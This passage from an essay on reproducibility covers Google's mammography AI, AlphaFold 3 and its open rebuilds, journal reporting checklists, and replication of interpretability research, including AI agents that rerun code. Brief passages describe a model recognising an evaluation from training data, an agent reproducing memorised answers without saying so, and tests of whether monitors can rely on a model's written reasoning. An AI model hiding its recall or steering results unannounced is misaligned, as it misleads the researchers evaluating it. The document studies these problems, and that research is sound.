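Their defence on the data was strong. The largest source of images was OPTIMAM, a British database that Google had helped to fund and any researcher could apply to use. Another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system whose ethics board had approved sharing them with Google but not with the public.

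Their reasons for withholding the code were weaker. They pointed out that Google had already released the main components, including the image networks and the augmentation software, and said that the rest mostly moved data around and managed jobs on internal computers. But code that handles data can determine how images are cropped or scaled. The team had also just left out settings that outsiders needed, which showed that its judgement of what they needed was unreliable.

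They gave four reasons for not releasing the trained model: regulators might treat it as a medical device, which people could misuse if it were released without oversight; liability for medical AI was unsettled; companies needed to make money from such technology to keep developing it; and attackers might be able to extract patient information from the weights. These are serious concerns, but they don't rule out every kind of release. Researchers at New York University had published the weights of their mammography model in 2019 without publishing their patients' images. The reply also didn't address the suggestion to publish predictions and diagnoses, which would not have required releasing the weights or the code.

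The commercial reason later became more concrete. According to *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions*, Google licensed the system to iCAD, a breast-imaging company, in late 2022, and the two companies signed a 20-year commercialisation agreement in 2023.

### Tests of the updated model

In March 2026, two studies reported on version 1.2 of the system. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. They counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those nobody had seen at the time. By this strict measure, the AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2%.

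The team then connected the system to two working services, where it assessed 9,266 new cases without influencing anyone's care. At first it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had chosen the recall threshold using mammograms about eight years old, and machines, patients and readers had all changed since. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The AI just met this target at one service (6.7% against 4.7%) but not at the other (10% against 4.7%). An outsider who had the model's weights would therefore also need to know how to set the threshold for each service.

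*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people make the final decision. In British screening, a panel settles disagreements between the two readers, and at some centres it reviews every proposed recall. The study used the original decisions for 45,602 women, replaced the second reader with the AI in one arm, and had 22 specialists work in pairs as the panel.

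The final results were almost the same with the AI (49.2% of cancers caught and 96.8% of healthy women cleared) as with two human readers (48.0% and 96.5%). Before the panels met, the AI arm had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screening rounds, about twice as many as the human arm. After the panels met, the figures were 8.8% for the AI arm and 5.9% for the human arm. The panels had overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, but they had some reason to distrust it. Among the 84 of these women whose tumour had a known location, the AI had marked only the wrong place in 36.

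These studies make Google's general claim more credible, but they don't confirm the numbers from 2020 because the new version has a different design, with one network for whole cases, one for finding lesions and one that combines them. The studies also weren't independent of Google. Kelly had co-signed the company's reply in 2020. In the study by Warren and colleagues, Google trained the readers to use the tool and used 10,000 cases from each centre to choose the tool's threshold. But public money funded the research, and hospitals and universities carried out much of it.

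Outsiders can now check more of the analysis. Warren and colleagues published the derived data behind their main findings, which is close to what the critics wanted in 2020. Researchers can also apply for the images, which takes two to twelve weeks, but they still can't run the model on them. Kelly and colleagues offer access to some of their remaining data "on reasonable request", the kind of promise that authors in biomedicine often failed to keep.

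The system has also not yet been shown to improve patients' care. Xi and Golden (2026), writing for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, say that it has yet to be proved effective in prospective clinical practice. O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, quotes a co-author who expects the work on panels to inform EDITH, a British trial that will compare several AI tools at 30 sites.

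### AlphaFold 3 at publication

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and potential drugs. One of its main results used PoseBusters, a public benchmark of 428 known structures in which a small molecule is bound to a protein. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square deviation between the predicted positions $x_i$ and the true positions $y_i$ of the molecule's $n$ atoms, after lining up the part of the protein around them:

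$$\mathrm{RMSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i-y_i\|^2}$$

A prediction succeeds if the root-mean-square distance between the predicted and actual positions of the molecule's atoms is below 2 ångströms. A molecule with three atoms that are 1, 1 and 3 ångströms out of place would just pass, at 1.91. AlphaFold 3 succeeded on about 76% of the structures.

The paper appeared on 8 May 2024 with detailed pseudocode but no working code or weights. Scientists could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial work, with a limit of ten predictions a day at launch. They could choose small molecules only from a short list of common ones, so they couldn't use the website to check the result on drug-like molecules, which was among the paper's most valuable claims.

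Within days, structural biologists and other researchers wrote an open letter to *Nature*, which more than 1,000 people signed. They argued that without the code, others could not properly test the claims or build on them. Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper and asked for the code but did not get it. *Nature*'s policy required authors to make code available to readers.

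The journal's editors defended the exception. Magdalena Skipper, the editor-in-chief, said that they could weigh other factors, including the risk that a tool might help someone make a biological weapon. In an editorial on 22 May, the editors added that private companies fund most of the world's research and development and never submit much of it to a journal. On this view, a paper with some details missing is better than no paper, because it has at least been through peer review. The argument is reasonable, but the exception gives companies an incentive to ask for the same treatment, and the reviewers in this case could not test the software either.

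DeepMind had meanwhile promised to release the code within six months, and released it on 11 November 2024. The licence allows only non-commercial use. Academics have to apply to Google for the weights and may not use the model's predictions to train a similar model. The release includes code for running the model but not for training it, so researchers can use it to confirm the reported accuracy but not to check whether the written training recipe is complete.

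### The rebuilds and what they had to guess

By then, other teams had built their own versions. Baidu released HelixFold3 in August 2024. In September, the start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1, which succeeded on 77% of PoseBusters structures. With 428 structures, each success rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 performed about equally well. In November, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which they reported to be about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. They published its training code and weights and allowed commercial use.

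The pseudocode left the rebuilders with some decisions to make. Ligo Biosciences, a start-up that began an open version soon after publication, noticed a likely error in the formula for the training loss. AlphaFold 3 learns by removing random noise from atomic positions, and the loss gives each example a weight that depends on the noise level $t$ and a constant $\sigma$, which is 16. The printed weight was

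$$\frac{t^2+\sigma^2}{(t+\sigma)^2}$$

but the earlier method on which it was based multiplies $t$ and $\sigma$ in the denominator instead of adding them. With the printed formula, examples with noise levels of 1 and 160 get nearly equal weights (0.89 and 0.83). With multiplication, the weights are 1.00 and 0.004, so the model learns far more from examples with little noise. One symbol thus changes what training emphasises by a factor of more than 200.

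Rebuilders also questioned the order of steps in the part of the network that processes related protein sequences. As written, the last update to the sequence information came too late to affect the output, so the Boltz-1 team changed the order. Chai Discovery made a larger change by adding information from a separate protein language model. The success of these rebuilds shows that the main design can reach the reported accuracy, but because they aren't exact copies, it doesn't prove that every line of the original description was right.

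### Why outsiders could rebuild only one of them

Most of the data for AlphaFold 3 came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. The rebuilders could also start from the code of AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind had released in 2021. When they had to guess, they could try both options and see which gave better predictions. They could also use PoseBusters to compare their finished models with the original on the same structures.

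Anyone rebuilding the screening model in 2020 could apply for the British images but not the American ones, and until October they had to guess half of the basic settings. Google had not reported a score on any public benchmark. If a rebuilt model had performed worse, nobody could have said whether the cause was a wrong guess, different patients or an error in the original paper. The groups that rebuilt circuit tracing were in a better position because they had detailed equations and could ask Anthropic's researchers for help.

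A rebuild also affects the companies' reasons for secrecy differently. It doesn't weaken the case for protecting patients' records. But once Boltz-1 was freely available, restricting AlphaFold 3's weights could do little to prevent misuse. The restriction could still protect Isomorphic Labs, which uses the technology to develop drugs, though rivals could now build on Boltz-1 too.

Scientists can measure the molecular structures that AlphaFold 3 predicts, so a different model with the same score supports the claim that such accuracy is possible. Many interpretability findings also lack this advantage. Finding a similar feature in another model would not confirm a claim about Claude in the same way.

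## Reporting checklists and organised checking

*Nature*'s editors waived their code rule for AlphaFold 3, but they had earlier made one of the best-studied attempts to get authors to report more information. In 2013 they began requiring life scientists to complete a reporting checklist, stating where in the manuscript each listed detail appears. Many of the details that Anthropic left out of its rhyme and emotion studies would fit on such a list. Researchers in medicine and biology have measured whether checklists change what authors disclose.

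### A randomised trial at PLOS ONE

ARRIVE is a 2010 guideline for reporting animal experiments. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested the ARRIVE checklist on 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For a randomly chosen half, staff asked authors to complete the checklist and give the page for each item. The other half went through the usual process, and neither authors nor reviewers knew about the study. The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored these on 38 items without knowing which group they came from.

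No paper in either group reported every relevant item. The median paper reported 39.5% of them with the checklist and 36.8% without it. Only the reporting of animals' living conditions, such as food and lighting, clearly improved, rising from 52% to 74% of papers. To judge whether bias could have affected an experiment, readers need to know whether the researchers assigned animals to groups at random, whether they were blinded, how they chose the sample size, and which animals they excluded. All four details appeared in 5 of the 340 papers without the checklist and 3 of the 332 with it.

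In the checklist group, 301 of the 332 accepted papers came with the completed form the journal had asked for, but nobody compared the forms with the manuscripts. An author could give a page number for a detail that was not there, and the paper would still proceed.

### Disclosure at the Nature journals

*Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) reports a better outcome. The study compared papers submitted to *Nature* and its sister journals before and after the journals introduced their checklist, and matched them with papers on similar topics from other publishers. Among papers with animal experiments, the number meeting all the relevant requirements on the same four details rose from 0 of 203 to 31 of 189 (16%). At the other publishers' journals, 1 of 164 papers met them before and 1 of 189 after, so a general trend towards better reporting does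 not explain the rise.

A paper could meet three of the four requirements by stating that the researchers had not taken the relevant precaution. The last column shows how many papers described taking it.

| Detail | Met the requirement before | Met it after | Described taking the precaution, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 17 of 170 (10%) | 116 of 170 (68%) | 19 |
| Blinding | 11 of 198 (6%) | 115 of 184 (63%) | 42 |
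| Sample size calculation | 7 of 196 (4%) | 117 of 182 (64%) | 27 |
| Excluded animals | 28 of 202 (14%) | 58 of 189 (31%) | Does not apply |

Much of the improvement came from researchers admitting that they had not taken a precaution. Of the 115 papers that met the blinding requirement, 73 did so by stating that nobody was blinded. This is still useful because readers then know to trust the result less. An AI company could similarly disclose how many steering strengths it tried on a closed model, or that it had not tested a second random seed.

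It is unclear why the checklist worked better at the Nature journals. Their list was shorter, and authors completed it while revising a paper the journal was already seriously considering, which may have made them more careful. The study was also not randomised, so other changes at the journals could have contributed. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* also links the checklist to better reporting, based on a comparison with *Cell*, which recommended similar details but did not require a checklist.

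### Endorsement and enforcement

The largest body of evidence concerns CONSORT, a checklist for randomised clinical trials that dates from 1996. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT reported trials more completely on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. On one of those five, papers in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely (99% interval 1.25 to 2.61) to explain how the researchers kept upcoming treatment assignments hidden from the people enrolling patients.

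None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors or attract more careful authors. Three of the review's authors also lead the group that maintains CONSORT. A journal could count as endorsing CONSORT just by recommending it in the instructions to authors. For animal research, *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* found that, five years after the ARRIVE guideline was published, there was no significant difference in fully reported items between journals that supported it and journals that did not.

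Later trials tested more active measures. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (2020), Blanco, Schroter and colleagues had a checker with CONSORT expertise review 12 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* for eight core items and send the authors specific requests for any that were missing. Another 12 manuscripts had only the usual peer review. After revision, the checked papers adequately reported an average of 7.0 items, compared with 5.7 for the others. The check took 87 minutes per paper.

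The trial was small, and the journal rejected six of the papers before revision, so the team had to assign them scores by a formula. But measures that take less effort have done worse in larger trials. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed reviewers a list of ten important items to check. Among 243 published trial reports, the average share of items reported adequately was 69% with the email and 67% without it. Among 178 published trial plans, it was 46% in both groups. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, built reporting items into templates for authors to write in and found no reliable evidence that this helped.

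Checklists seem to work best when someone compares the answers with the paper and can ask for what is missing. Nobody has to do this when a company publishes on its own site.

### Checklists at AI conferences

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, by Pineau, Sinha and colleagues, describes a programme in which machine-learning researchers adopted similar tools. The programme combined a checklist with a policy on submitting code and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce published papers. NeurIPS now rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. This makes researchers include the form, as *PLOS ONE* tried to do, but does not ensure that their answers are accurate.

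NeurIPS prefers code that others can run without additions, and authors who cannot provide it must explain why. Acceptable reasons include special hardware and commercial software, unless the software contains the algorithm the paper presents as its contribution. For closed models, NeurIPS allows limited access but still expects other researchers to have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Its checklist guidelines do not specify what would be enough. Access to Claude's public service, for example, would not be enough to check the Golden Gate Bridge claim.

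Language researchers have used a checklist since 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson et al., 2023) analysed 10,405 sets of answers and found signs that authors reported more about their settings and computing use after the checklist was introduced, but authors claimed to release their code for only 46% of submissions. These answers show only what authors said they had disclosed. ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language conferences, uses the current version, which draws on the NeurIPS checklist and also has authors discuss their work's limitations.

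AI may make checklist answers easier to check. At NeurIPS 2024, researchers volunteered 234 papers to try an assistant that compared each paper's checklist with its manuscript. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that over 70% of those surveyed found it useful. The survey measured volunteers' opinions, so it is weaker evidence than the *BMJ Open* trial, in which blinded assessors scored the revised papers. An assistant that reads only the manuscript also cannot verify that the experiment was run as described.

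### Unstated assumptions in interpretability

A general checklist covers settings, data and code, but not the assumptions that connect an experiment to its conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability papers omit these assumptions. When steering with a feature changes a model's behaviour, the experiment shows that the intervention had an effect. To conclude that the feature is a unit the model uses, researchers must also assume that the SAE found the model's own units rather than one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations.

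Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*. None had a section listing such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None included a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial substitute. Five, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, treated a score or an intervention's effect as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, and three more did so in part. The two that kept the questions separate were both studies of how interpretability methods go wrong.

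One of those two, by Makelov and colleagues, shows what can happen when an assumption fails. Researchers had changed a model's activations along a direction they believed represented a feature, and the behaviour changed as expected. But activating a direction at right angles to it, within the same small region of activation space, produced the same change, so the first result alone could not show that the model relied on the feature's direction.

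The audit itself is limited. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Two people then coded 30 papers, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which could hardly reveal whether a paper had a section on assumptions. They agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in 57% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

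Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.26 implies that the coders would have agreed by chance in about 42% of cases. They mostly differed over whether an informal remark about limitations counts as disclosure, and a journal enforcing such a rule would face the same difficulty.

The proposal does not depend on the exact counts. Authors would state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. Anthropic could do all this for Claude without releasing anything about the model's weights.

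### A public record of criticism

Lan and colleagues doubt that a fixed checklist would suit a field whose methods change so quickly. They want researchers to keep reviewing papers after publication, on a shared platform for failed replications, small corrections and partial results. Their main example is the pair of contradictory studies, published in 2023 and 2024, that a third study reconciled in 2025. Anyone relying on either of the first two had to wait at least a year to learn that both were partly right.

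Much of this information already exists, but it is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. Paulo and Belrose, for example, learned about the shared seed in the first Gemma Scope from a private message. Lan and colleagues also propose recording which claims depend on which experiments and assumptions. With such a record, a reader who learned about the shared seed could have found every published comparison it might affect.

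Guidelines would come from these discussions. Early examples include running a method on a random model to confirm that it finds nothing, reporting failures as well as successes, and testing whether a feature misses some instances of its concept. Several studies of SAEs and emotion vectors have shown why these tests are needed. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they would let researchers revise the guidelines as evidence accumulates. The platform is still a proposal, and it would need many researchers to contribute work that rarely earns a publication.

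### Programmes that repeat published work

Second Look Research produces open-source replications of interpretability and other AI safety research, and ran a fellowship for this purpose in summer 2026. The fellows found that some published code was incomplete, some used different settings from the paper, and some studies had released no code.

Once the group has a working version of an experiment, it can repeat the experiment on newer models, usually for less than $5,000. The group repeated Google's experiments on whether monitors can rely on a model's written reasoning, and found that the results still held for models such as GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is closed, but these experiments needed only the text it produces. However, a newer model's training data may include descriptions of the original study, and the model may then recognise the test.

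NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also gives replicators a new place to present their work by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official part of the December 2026 conference. Researchers can submit successful replications as well as failed ones, so they get some reward for confirming a result. However, submissions must concern papers from leading conferences and journals since 2025. On that wording, a replication of a finding that Anthropic published only on its own site would not qualify.

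### An agent that reruns the code

Rerunning other people's code takes time that few reviewers have. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, a set of AI agents that do this for interpretability research. The agents check 23 items in three groups: whether the claims fit the evidence, whether the code runs and gives the reported results, and whether the finding extends to a new model or new data. One agent repeats the experiment without seeing the original report, and another compares the two sets of results.

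The team tested the system on 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by repeating known studies and half by exploring open questions, and people had written the other ten. Human experts using the same checklist found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had missed. In one project, the validation code checked only whether an item was on a list, not whether it was valid for the task. In others, files were missing, or the criteria for selecting data had gaps that became apparent only when an agent tried to follow them.

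The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the experts on more than 80% of judgements in each of the three groups. Agreement averaged about 45% for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. These versions also marked too many projects as failing, so a critical review from an AI that has not run the code deserves some suspicion.

Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms. The team ran the system three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. If each run wrongly failed 2% of items, independently of the others, the combined rate would be

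$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

or about 40 false alarms if all 23 items applied to all 30 projects. The experts gave the system's evaluations an average of at least 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of its criticisms were sound, but they rated only one run per project. The experts were also three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each project.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item. AI agents produced most of them, so this figure is not an estimate of the failure rate for published papers.

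### Right answers from memory

An agent can also appear to replicate a finding when it is only recalling it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six previously described circuits (groups of components that together perform a task). The agent designed its own experiments to work out what each component did. Its explanations matched the published ones fairly well, and so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

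The team then asked Claude about the best-known of these circuits without giving it any experiments. This circuit lets GPT-2 complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Claude listed the circuit's components by layer and number and described their roles. For a second task, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one.

The agent had memorised the circuit, but this was hard to notice from its ordinary work. Its output never mentioned recognising the circuit, rarely used the original paper's terms, and contained mistakes. GPT-5, which graded the explanations, had also memorised the circuit.

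To test how much the agent relied on its experiments, the team mixed the real results with shuffled ones. Performance barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The agent was therefore using the evidence, but its tolerance of smaller amounts of noise could come from either memory or an ability to detect the pattern despite the noise.

Published explanations are also an imperfect standard for grading agents. One paper had labelled a component of Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested the component on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly disagreed with the label could therefore be marked wrong.

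Haklay and colleagues suggest a test that needs no answer key. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the test to score how well a grouping of components fits the model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average, the experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's between −0.13 and 0.07. The agent's groupings were better than chance but usually worse than the experts'. The test requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models.

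### Cheaper replication and closed models

Agents could make work on stand-in models much more thorough. For example, an agent could vary Jeong's eight settings one at a time on a dozen open models to find out which ones change the emotion map. The null result on introspection in Llama might have been different if the researcher could have easily searched every layer. However, methods such as natural language autoencoders would still need a lot of computing, even with agents.

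Researchers could also use AI agents to measure how complete a written method is. They could give the same paper to ten agents, have each write its own code, and compare the results on one open model. If the results agreed, the missing details would probably not matter much. If they differed, the agents' choices would show which details the company should publish. Agents based on the same language model may fill a gap with the same guess, so the test should use agents based on several models. Each agent should also record its guesses, as Hollowell did by hand, because an unrecorded guess hides the gap from everyone who uses the code.

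An agent that has read about Anthropic's results could complicate such tests by steering its choices towards those results without saying so. Researchers could check for this by giving some agents shuffled data, as Haklay and colleagues did, and seeing whether they still report the published finding.

None of this gives outsiders access to Claude's activations, and careful repeats on open models, however many, could not refute a claim that is only about Claude. Agents could help more if Anthropic ran them on its own computers. Outsiders could write the test, the scoring rules and the list of numbers to report, and an agent could run the experiment on Claude without anyone outside seeing the weights. Readers would still have to trust that Anthropic had run the test unchanged and reported every result, unless a reviewer with confidential access observed the process.
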